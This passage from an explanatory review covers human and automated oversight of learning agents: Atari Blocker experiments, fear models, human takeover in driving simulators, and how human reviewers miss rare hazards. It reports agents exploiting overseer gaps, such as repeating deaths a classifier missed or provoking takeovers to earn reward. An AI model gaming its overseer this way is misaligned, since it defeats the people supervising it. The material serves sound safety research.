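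An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The top of the screen looks different from the rest of the level, and the Blocker had presumably not learned to recognise the danger there.

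The agent didn't need to understand the Blocker to do this. It explored partly at random, the Blocker missed some unusual deaths, and the agent repeated those deaths because they earned points. Training an agent under an imperfect overseer can therefore amount to a search for the hazards that the overseer misses. In that case, the miss rate on early frames will underestimate the later rate, because the mix of hazards changes as the agent learns.

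In 20 minutes, the researchers looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, corrected mistakes in the labels and trained it again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so the Blocker had apparently learned some of its errors from the labels.

It is encouraging that a correction that took so little effort helped so much. But the researchers made it only after the agent had died many times, and in a real task those deaths would have been the harm they wanted to prevent. They also could not be sure that the corrected Blocker had no other gaps, since agents had found different ones in an even earlier version.

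### Why penalties alone were not enough

Blocking would be unnecessary if a large enough penalty could teach an agent to avoid catastrophes. To test this, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The algorithm for Space Invaders limited every reward and penalty to one point, which ruled out such a large penalty. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

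The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because its newer training data no longer contain it. Once a Pong agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience no longer includes penalties for entering it. The network keeps changing as it learns other things, and eventually the agent enters the zone again. It is then penalised, relearns to avoid the zone and starts to forget again.

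The agent might also have attempted catastrophes by chance, because it chose its actions at random from probabilities given by its network and could occasionally pick a bad action that had a very low probability. To separate the two causes, the researchers counted the catastrophes that a Pong agent attempted under the Blocker, with learning switched on or off and with or without the random choice.

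| How the agent chose its actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the network's probabilities | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the likeliest action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by the network's probabilities | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the likeliest action | Off | 0 (0) |

Switching off learning reduced attempts at catastrophic actions, whether or not the agent still chose its actions randomly. Removing the random choice while learning continued increased them. Forgetting therefore seems to be the main cause of the attempts. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

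Those swings are a reason for caution about the zero in the table. Switching off learning freezes the network in its current state, and an agent frozen at a bad moment would presumably do much worse. The Blocker has an advantage because its training is over, so it keeps blocking an action even after the agent has forgotten to avoid it.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this cycle of forgetting. It studied the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates the total future reward of each action and typically trains on a store of recent experience. Once the last catastrophe drops out of the store, the training data no longer contain any penalty for it. Keeping all past experience doesn't solve the problem, because catastrophes then make up an ever smaller share of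 the data.

In one very simple game, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn. The reward equals the position, so the best strategy is to stay as far right as possible without falling off the edge. A DQN quickly learned to do this, but after more training it began moving right on every turn and fell off.

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is near. Each time the agent suffers a catastrophe, the states from the last few steps go into a store of dangerous states, and the earlier ones go into a store of safe states. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each store, so dangerous states never become rare in its data. The agent then trains towards this value for each action:

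target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. F(s′) is the fear model's estimate of the probability that a catastrophe is near, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy is rarely in a dangerous state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that policy is in a dangerous state at most a fraction ε of the time, the reduction is at most λε. With λ = 40, the value they used on the hill, and ε = 0.001, the reduction is at most 0.04.

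On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In another task, agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers at first counted only a short stretch before each fall as dangerous, and some agents kept failing because the fear model warned them only in the last five moves. As with locally avoidable catastrophes, a warning is useful only while some action can still help, and by then it was too late to save the pole. Counting 20 moves as dangerous gave better results.

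The Atari results were more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and found that fear raised the agent's reward in all three games they tried. It also reduced lives lost in Asteroids, but not in Seaquest, a submarine game. The researchers suspect that the agent had found a way of playing Seaquest in which losing lives raised its reward, much as it did in Road Runner.

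A fear model learns only from catastrophes that have happened, so it cannot prevent every catastrophe. It is useful in a simulator, or wherever a few early failures are tolerable. The Blocker can prevent even the first catastrophe because a person recognises the danger beforehand. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) returns to fear as an agent's internal signal and draws on research into fear in animals and people.

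Agents built on language models also repeat old mistakes, although probably for different reasons. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed 185 earlier mistakes on three benchmarks. When an ordinary agent got one of these tasks right on a new attempt, it succeeded again at the second encounter in 52.4% of cases and kept succeeding through the third in 42.9%. Storing lessons from each corrected mistake raised these figures to 76.9% and 67.3%. Some of the repeated failures may have happened because the first success was lucky. Luck was not a plausible explanation for the Pong agent's behaviour with random choice removed.

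### What it costs to train an overseer

Let t be the average time a person takes to judge one frame. If training the Blocker takes N_all labelled frames, the human labour is:

C = t × N_all

A Blocker can't learn what a catastrophe looks like from safe frames alone, so it also needs some number N of frames in which the agent attempts a catastrophe. If the person sees ρ frames for each of these, then N_all = ρ × N, and:

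C = t × ρ × N

The hazard frequency per frame is 1/ρ. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the new agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames (ρ ≈ 166), and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. The person therefore worked for 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and after 200,000 frames ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, perhaps one already trained in a similar game, teaching the classifier that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds of labour. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

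Training an overseer therefore takes more human labour when the agent is safer. If hazards become ten times rarer, the labour rises tenfold, although the Blocker still learns from only 120 catastrophes. Developers can't skip the overseer when an agent seems safe, because they may not know whether it will behave as well on the new task.

Human overseers also have to work longer if some hazards appear only late in a task. Saunders and colleagues consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, some of which have ledges that a player can fall from and die. An agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch it. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the rate for Pong, watching would take about two and a half years without a break.

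The scheme still saves a lot of labour compared with having a person watch all of the training. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report in a shorter version of *Trial without Error* that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, while supervising the full run of 5 million frames would have taken 125. (The 125 hours appear to assume one judgment for every four frames, since the agent chose a new action only that often.)

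Reducing any term in the formula would help, but t can't fall very far because people need at least a tenth of a second per frame. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would reduce N. ρ would fall if the agent deliberately sought out catastrophes early in training while someone blocked them, which is a form of enrichment. An agent that only learns faster could make things worse, because it would stop attempting catastrophes before the Blocker had enough examples to learn from.

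N, the number of labelled examples needed to train an overseer, has probably fallen most since 2017. A developer can now give a language model a written description of dangerous commands and have it screen an agent's actions without first collecting 120 labelled examples. Testing that overseer still requires examples of hazards, and bounding its miss rate at 1% takes 300 of them. If hazards occurred naturally in 1 in 100,000 actions and people spent 0.8 seconds on each action, finding 300 would take about 278 days without a break. The search would probably take longer for commands, which people usually judge more slowly than frames of Pong.

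### Handing over intervention in robotics

Several later systems also divide the work between a person and a program. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system closely similar to the Blocker, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. The policy provides a sequence of recovery actions, which could help when replacing a single action is not enough.

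*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that robot training systems generally still rely on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and make the correction. It instead uses a program that learns alongside the robot to decide when to intervene, correct the robot and return control, with a person as backup. Unlike the fixed Blocker in Road Runner, this program can adapt when the robot reaches new situations, but continued learning could in principle also make it forget what it learned earlier.

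### When an agent should ask for help

In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says a person can't leave the Blocker in charge if new kinds of situation appear late in training. The person has to keep watching, or something has to detect the new situation and call them back. He would prefer an agent that recognises when a situation is new and asks for feedback only then.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) is a theoretical study of an agent that, at each step, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances over all steps is the chance of getting through safely. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of steps.

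Their first result is that this is impossible in general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 equally common kinds of situation, and that learning the right action in one tells the agent nothing about the others. There are two possible actions, and the wrong one carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. A mentor who knows every right action would be completely safe. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps knows the right action in at most 1,000 kinds of situation. It has to guess in the others, so it makes around 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

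Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn, and that an action that is right in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. Their algorithm maintains an estimate of the mentor's policy and checks it by occasionally asking the mentor questions at random. Before acting on the estimate, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. Learning the pattern keeps mistakes infrequent, and the similarity check keeps each one from being very dangerous. As the number of steps grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps with a question approach zero.

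A useful agent has to do its job as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to an agent that collects rewards in a world where some actions permanently rule out others. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it again asks for help less and less often.

The guarantee is a long way from practical use. The bound on questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred, which is nearly constant supervision. The researchers suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

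The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. In Road Runner, a good measure would probably have prompted a question when the agent reached the top of the screen. A poor measure could lead the agent to treat a dangerous new situation as familiar and act with no human watching.

Experiments have begun to measure when agents ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent has to decide when to act and when to hand control to a simulated expert. The agent never interacts with an expert during training, so it can't memorise when the expert was useful.

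*EqC* (2026) tests a handover on a real robot that folds clothes. The robot's policy started from 18 demonstrations and continuously monitors a signal of its own reliability. When the signal stays beyond a threshold, an AI agent takes over and finishes the fold, and its actions become new training data for the robot. The agent first had to practise on half-folded clothes. The experiment is a proof of concept, and a mistake in it would do very little harm.

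Language-model agents do badly when they have to notice that they need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs but lets the agent ask for it. Frontier models completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. The benchmark's score for asking penalizes both unnecessary and missing questions, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

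Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that score improved both its questions and its task results, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. That is a good sign for Saunders's proposal, but recognising missing information differs from recognising danger. An agent can have every detail it needs to carry out an action, such as deleting a database, and still fail to see that the action is dangerous.

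## Driving simulators with a supervisor who can take over

In the Atari experiments, an overseer could prevent a catastrophe by replacing one move. But a simulated car heading for an obstacle may need several seconds of braking and steering, so the supervisor takes control and hands it back once the danger has passed.

Researchers use simulators with a supervisor who can take over in two kinds of study. In a training study, a person supervises a car while it learns, and researchers then test how well the car drives alone. The main results are about the car, and the study can succeed even if the supervisor is mediocre. In a takeover experiment, researchers script the car's behaviour and measure how the person responds.

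### Roads full of obstacles

The training studies mostly use MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles road maps at random, so researchers can train a car on one set of roads and test it on another. The car must steer, accelerate and brake to reach a destination while avoiding other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles, which the simulator places at random. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds 1 to the safety cost for each collision, so hitting a cone counts as much as hitting another car.

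Every scene contains obstacles, so nearly every episode contains a hazard. Frequent hazards suit a car that needs to learn quickly, but they make the supervisor's job very different from watching a car that almost never goes wrong.

### How takeovers train the car

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a training method called HACO. At each step, the agent proposes a steering angle and an amount of acceleration or braking. A person watches the screen with both hands on a steering wheel. If danger seems imminent, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel and starts driving.

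The system records the situation, the agent's proposed action and whether the person has taken over. During a takeover, it also records what the person does. The agent gets no reward for progress and no penalty for crashing, so it learns what good driving is from the person's interventions.

After a takeover, the system raises its estimate of the value of the person's action and lowers its estimate for the action that the agent proposed in the same situation. It also passes these values back to earlier moments, so that the agent learns to steer towards situations the person would like. The agent then looks for actions that maximise:

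value of the action + randomness of the agent's choices − expected cost of future takeovers

The randomness term encourages the agent to try different actions wherever the person permits them. The last term discourages takeovers. It depends on a cost that the system charges only at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos θ

To calculate θ, the system treats each action as an arrow with two components, steering and acceleration, and takes the angle between the agent's arrow and the person's. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. (The lengths of the arrows don't matter, so an agent that brakes gently where the person brakes hard pays nothing if neither steers.)

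People react late, so the agent may already have begun to correct its mistake by the time the person takes over. A fixed cost for every takeover would be simpler, but it would then punish the correction. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed cost, the car learned to stay at its starting point. The cosine cost reduces this problem because it is small when the agent is already doing what the person does.

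### Why the agent learns to provoke takeovers

The agent's value estimates reflect the combined driving of the agent and the person. If the person drives well after taking over, and takeovers carry no penalty, the agent rates actions that cause a takeover as good. Without the penalty, the car in the HACO experiment drove straight towards the edge of the road. It never reached its destination in tests without a supervisor.

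Peng and colleagues had anticipated this problem in HACO's predecessor, where a program acted as the supervisor. The program took over whenever its own driving policy gave the agent's action too low a probability. An agent could collect high rewards by always driving dangerously and relying on the program to take over. To prevent this, they set a limit on takeovers per episode and raised the penalty when the agent exceeded it.

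In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) tried giving the agent a reward of +1 for every action the person took during a takeover. They could not attach a matching penalty to the agent's rejected actions, because nobody knew what would have happened if the car had carried them out. The agent learned to misbehave constantly, because it earned the reward for as long as the person stayed in control.

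The agent here benefits from a supervisor who catches its mistakes, whereas the Road Runner agent benefited from deaths that the Blocker missed, so better supervision would not solve the problem. Even an agent that can't drive at all would score well on a test that counted only the crashes that happened with the supervisor present.

### What supervision achieved in HACO

Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The person drove for 8,316 of those steps (28%), and there were about 30 crashes. In tests on new roads without a supervisor, the car reached its destination in 83% of episodes and crashed an average of 0.79 times per episode. The human expert reached the destination in 98% of episodes and crashed an average of 0.16 times. Even the expert did much worse than the trained TORCS driver, which failed once in about 1,000 episodes but had no scattered obstacles to avoid.

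The best unsupervised agent reached a similar success rate of 82%, but it needed a million steps and crashed about 2,770 times while learning. Li and colleagues emphasise that HACO had around a hundred times fewer crashes. Much of that difference comes from its shorter training, however. HACO crashed about once per 1,000 steps and the unsupervised agent about 2.8 times. The total is what matters to anyone who has to pay for the crashes, but the rate per step is a better guide to how much protection the supervisor provided. (Even that comparison is rough, because the unsupervised agent had much longer to improve.)

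The 30 crashes don't give a miss rate for the supervisor either. Nobody counted the hazards the supervisor prevented, and some crashes may have happened while the supervisor was driving. In the later study by Peng and colleagues, people crashed 39 times during 30,000 steps of demonstrations in MetaDrive.

Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the risk during training. Let ε be the highest chance, at any step, that the person's own action is unsafe, and κ a limit on the chance that the person lets an unsafe action through. With the settings they used, the expected number of failures, with later failures weighted less, is at most 100 × (ε + κ) plus a term that is small when ε is small. If ε and κ are both 0.1%, the first term is 0.2. But the experiment did not measure κ, which is an assumption about how attentive the person is.

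Only one person took part in each experiment. The main experiment had three runs, and each variation had one. In one variation, the person took over less often but drove for longer each time, and the car's success rate fell to 40%. This suggests that HACO depends on frequent corrections, but a single run is weak evidence.

### Later training methods

Peng and colleagues simplified the learning rule. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced, then spreads these values to other moments. Takeovers become rarer as the car improves, so records of the agent's own driving would gradually outnumber records of the person's actions. PVP therefore draws half of each training batch from the takeovers. The Atari research used a similar remedy in its fear model to stop an agent from forgetting rare dangers.

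PVP also removes the randomness from the agent's driving, because supervisors found a jittery car tiring to watch and hard to correct. In a user study that scored stress out of 5, with higher scores meaning less stress, supervisors gave PVP 4.7 and HACO 2.3. The way an agent works may therefore affect how well people can supervise it, even when safety is equal.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces PPL, a system that helps the supervisor look ahead. Once a second, PPL predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its current action, and draws the path on the screen as dots. The dots are red if the path ends in a collision and green if it is safe. If the supervisor takes over, PPL treats the correction as what they would also prefer in the next few predicted situations, and trains the agent on those too.

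Predicting too few situations teaches the agent little about the danger ahead. Predicting too many is also a problem, because a correction that suits the current situation may be wrong half a second later. Four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best in MetaDrive.

It isn't clear how much the coloured path helps a person notice hazards. In the experiments that removed parts of PPL, a program stood in for the person and took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. The full method succeeded in 81% of tests, compared with 42% for a version that learned only from the program's demonstrations. Training on predicted situations therefore helps, but these experiments don't test whether the display keeps a human supervisor alert, because the program always checks the prediction.

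In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built on PVP with H-DSAC, a method that estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The table compares results from MetaDrive experiments with human supervisors.

| Experiment and control device | Method | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | Crashes in training | Success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
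| HACO, steering wheel | HACO | 30,000 | 8,300 | 30 | 83% |
| PVP, keyboard | PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |
| PVP, keyboard | HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| PPL, gamepad | PPL | 10,000 | 2,900 | — | 76% |
| PPL, gamepad | PVP | 10,000 | 4,900 | — | 46% |
| PPL, gamepad | HACO | 10,000 | 6,300 | — | 11% |
| H-DSAC, steering wheel | H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |
| H-DSAC, steering wheel | PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 80% |

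HACO's success rate fell from 83% in its original experiment to 14% when Peng and colleagues ran it with a keyboard. The keyboard may explain part of the drop, since keys allow less delicate steering than a wheel, but the supervisor also changed and the 14% seems to come from a single run. The 11% that Cai and colleagues report is less surprising, because they gave every method only 10,000 steps. Success rates in these studies depend on the combination of method, person and device, so I would not rank methods across rows from different experiments.

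### Takeover experiments

Carmakers need to know how drivers behave when automation reaches its limits. A car with Level 2 automation steers and controls its speed, while the driver remains responsible throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. Recent takeover experiments mostly resemble Level 3, because a warning comes before the hazard.

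In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 licensed drivers with an average age of 28. After two minutes of practice, each driver took six automated trips, each with one hazard. In three trips, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped. In the other three, a crashed or stationary vehicle blocked the left lane. Each time, the driver heard a spoken request to take control.

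Before the message, the drivers had nothing else to do, held a conversation or performed a memory task. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable in response to pedestrians than to the blocked lane. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the secondary task did.

The main measure of duration ran from the driver's first meaningful use of the brake, accelerator or steering wheel after the message until the car was clear of the hazard. It leaves out the time the driver took to notice anything, so it does not show that distraction matters little. The researchers also excluded trips in which they could not identify any such response. This is reasonable for a study of vehicle handling, but in a study of oversight a driver who never responds counts as a miss, which is probably the most important result.

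In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 41 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a real car's cockpit surrounded by a large projection screen. The simulated car travelled at 100 km/h along a motorway towards roadworks in the leftmost lane. When prompted to take over, the driver had to slow down and move right. Before the prompt, drivers watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. The researchers also varied the traffic, the format of the prompt and how early it came.

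They mainly aimed to predict which takeovers would go badly. They trained a simulated driver in MetaDrive with three human limitations: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to rapidly approaching objects, and a delay of up to two seconds before acting. During a real takeover, the system compares the person's steering and braking with the behaviour of many simulated drivers and keeps adjusting its estimate of that person's limitations. The adaptive version predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adapt.

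Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to taking over safely. If the same is true of people who supervise software, checking that a reviewer has opened every command would reveal little about whether they would stop a dangerous one.

### A hazard that nobody announces

Neither experiment shows how well drivers notice hazards on their own. In the study by Azimi and colleagues, the spoken message came before every hazard and never without one, so it was in effect a perfect alarm. An agent about to delete the wrong database provides no such alarm. It may ask for permission, but it also asks before many harmless commands.

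The most direct test would be a long, uneventful drive followed by a single unannounced hazard. Azimi and colleagues cite earlier research finding that long periods of passive monitoring make drivers less vigilant, slow their takeovers and raise the risk of a crash when automation fails. They also cite evidence that drivers are worse at noticing hidden hazards in time and collide with them more often. Their own experiment used repeated, announced hazards, so it can't show how large these effects are for a single unexpected one.

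One reason to avoid the more direct test is that it needs many drivers, because a person who has been surprised once expects it to happen again. The 38 drivers provided up to 228 takeovers over six trips each, but a surprise experiment would have provided only 38. If 10% of drivers failed to react, there would be about four failures, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% after a short drive to 20% after a long one, researchers would need about 200 drivers in each group.

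Anthropic's experiment with swapped permission prompts is closer to this design than either driving study is, because each tester faced a single unannounced hazard. With 1,053 testers, the standard error on the share who refused the command was about one percentage point. Recruiting a thousand people to approve commands on their own computers is much cheaper than putting them all in a driving simulator.

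### What frequent hazards teach the supervisor

Frequent hazards keep a supervisor busy. In the HACO experiment, the supervisor drove for about 14 of the 50 minutes, and participants rested for at least three hours between sessions. This protects the quality of the training data, but it removes most of the boredom and fatigue that would make real supervision hard.

Frequent hazards also change how a driver should respond to a weak sign of trouble. Suppose a movement at the roadside is 20 times as likely when a hazard is coming as when it isn't. On a simulated road where a hazard is coming half the time, someone who sees the movement should be 95% sure of one. If a hazard is coming only one time in 10,000, the same movement raises the probability to just 0.2%. A participant who has already met several hazards therefore has good reason to brake at once in a situation where an equally attentive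 driver on a quiet road has good reason to wait.

Fast reactions in a session full of hazards may therefore be a poor guide to reactions when hazards are rare, even if the participants never get bored. Reweighting the results would not fix this, because the frequency of hazards changes how people behave in the same situation. Researchers who study attention to rare targets in other fields face the same problem.

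The training studies add a further difficulty because they treat a lack of intervention as approval. Peng and colleagues assume that the supervisor is attentive throughout. If the supervisor starts to trust the car and stops watching closely, takeovers will become rarer and the agent will learn that its unnoticed mistakes were acceptable. A falling takeover rate could therefore mean that the car has improved or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. In a simulator, where crashes do no harm, researchers can find out which by testing the car without the supervisor.

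### From the simulator to the road

Li and colleagues at Tianjin University tried H-DSAC on a real vehicle, which drove on campus roads among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. A driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps, which the researchers describe as about two hours, although at their stated rate of ten steps a second it would take about 2.8 hours.

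At first the vehicle behaved almost at random and the driver took over often. The driver took over less often between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, then more often at around 50,000, when the vehicle met more complicated traffic. By 80,000 steps it could complete its training route without help. It also drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction.

This is good evidence that a person can train a car on real roads in a few hours, but the vehicle learned to drive on the campus, so the result isn't evidence that a car trained in MetaDrive can drive on real roads. The researchers made the two settings more similar by converting the vehicle's laser measurements into a list of 240 distances like the one MetaDrive provides. Differences in lighting, sensor noise and vehicle dynamics can still make a policy trained in a simulator perform worse outside it.

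The road test also provides less evidence about safety than the simulator tests. Li and colleagues describe successful manoeuvres and plot the takeover rate, but they give no crash count or success rate for the road. By the 3/n rule, even 100 independent trips without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 3% per trip.

The vehicle test does not show whether supervisors behave the same way on the road. A person in a real car may take over earlier because a crash could injure them, or may grow more complacent over months of safe driving than anyone could in a single session. To find out, researchers would need to compare how the same people react to similar hazards in a simulator and on a closed track, including some hazards that come without warning.

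## How reviewers perform when hazards are rare

Like a person who approves an agent's commands, airport screeners and radiologists examine mostly harmless items and have to catch the rare dangerous one. Research on such work distinguishes the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, from the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer targets the longer they have been on watch. Someone who reviews an agent's work all day may suffer from both. A break might restore their attention, but it would not remove the prevalence effect, because hazards would still be rare.

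### Rare targets in luggage and X-rays

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

People may miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that up to one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Dangerous commands probably vary in the same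 way, so a reviewer who has seen several may still never have seen the kind that deletes a backup.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that new security officers were still susceptible to the effect after training. A short block with many threats and feedback after every answer made the officers more willing to report a threat, and they remained so in later blocks where threats were rare again.

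*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies for missing rare targets, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only the bursts of frequent targets helped, and they also increased false alarms. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners at work. Rarity alone can't explain those rates, because some real tumours and weapons are hard to see however often they appear.

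### Ability and willingness

Rarity could make reviewers miss more hazards, either by making them worse at telling hazards from harmless items or by making them less willing to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which varies randomly but is stronger on average for hazards, and that the reviewer raises an alarm when the impression exceeds a threshold.

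Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from a hazard and the average from a harmless item, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If the hit rate is the share of hazards caught, then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. The reviewers in this table are invented:

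| Reviewer | d′ | c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Less willing to raise an alarm | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Less able to recognise hazards | 1 | 0 | 31% | 31% |

The second reviewer misses more hazards but raises fewer false alarms, while the third does worse on both.

Real reviewers at low prevalence look more like the second. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of searches contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. Rarity shifted the criterion towards answering "no target" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These standard deviations measure differences between people, so they are not changes in c itself. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, and its interval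 included zero.

The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Most low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%.

Some of this shift is sensible. If r is the share of items that are hazards, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should raise an alarm when:

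(chance of this impression from a hazard) / (chance of it from a harmless item) > [(1 − r) / r] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the original reviewer in the table, using the best threshold, misses 54% of hazards when one item in ten is a hazard and 90% when one in 100 is. At one in 100, that threshold minimizes the total number of mistakes but leaves the reviewer nearly useless as a safeguard. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at one in 100 is back at the midpoint, and the reviewer misses 16% of hazards. Losing a production database is surely far more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal.

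A criterion shift describes a pattern of answers but doesn't explain it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when little is happening.

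But inattention should also reduce measured sensitivity. If the original reviewer approved half of all commands without reading them, the hit rate would fall to 42%, the false-alarm rate to 8%, and the calculated d′ from 2 to about 1.2. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop in sensitivity, so I doubt that skipped items explain most of the effect in these experiments, though they might explain more of it after months in a real job.

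### What the reviewer expects

People can adjust to hazards being rare only if they know that they are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after every answer, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. In some tasks, including one about road hazards, the shift appeared only with feedback.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Too Much of the Same*. They asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, with no feedback and the same instructions for every mix. People classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. When smooth galaxies were rare, people classified 79% of them correctly, which was not significantly different from the 72% for the even mix.

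The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they may have begun to doubt it and wrongly switched. This explanation is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis. A person who has approved thousands of harmless commands has little reason to expect an even mix, however, so the usual prevalence effect seems the more likely danger when people oversee agents.

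### Time on watch

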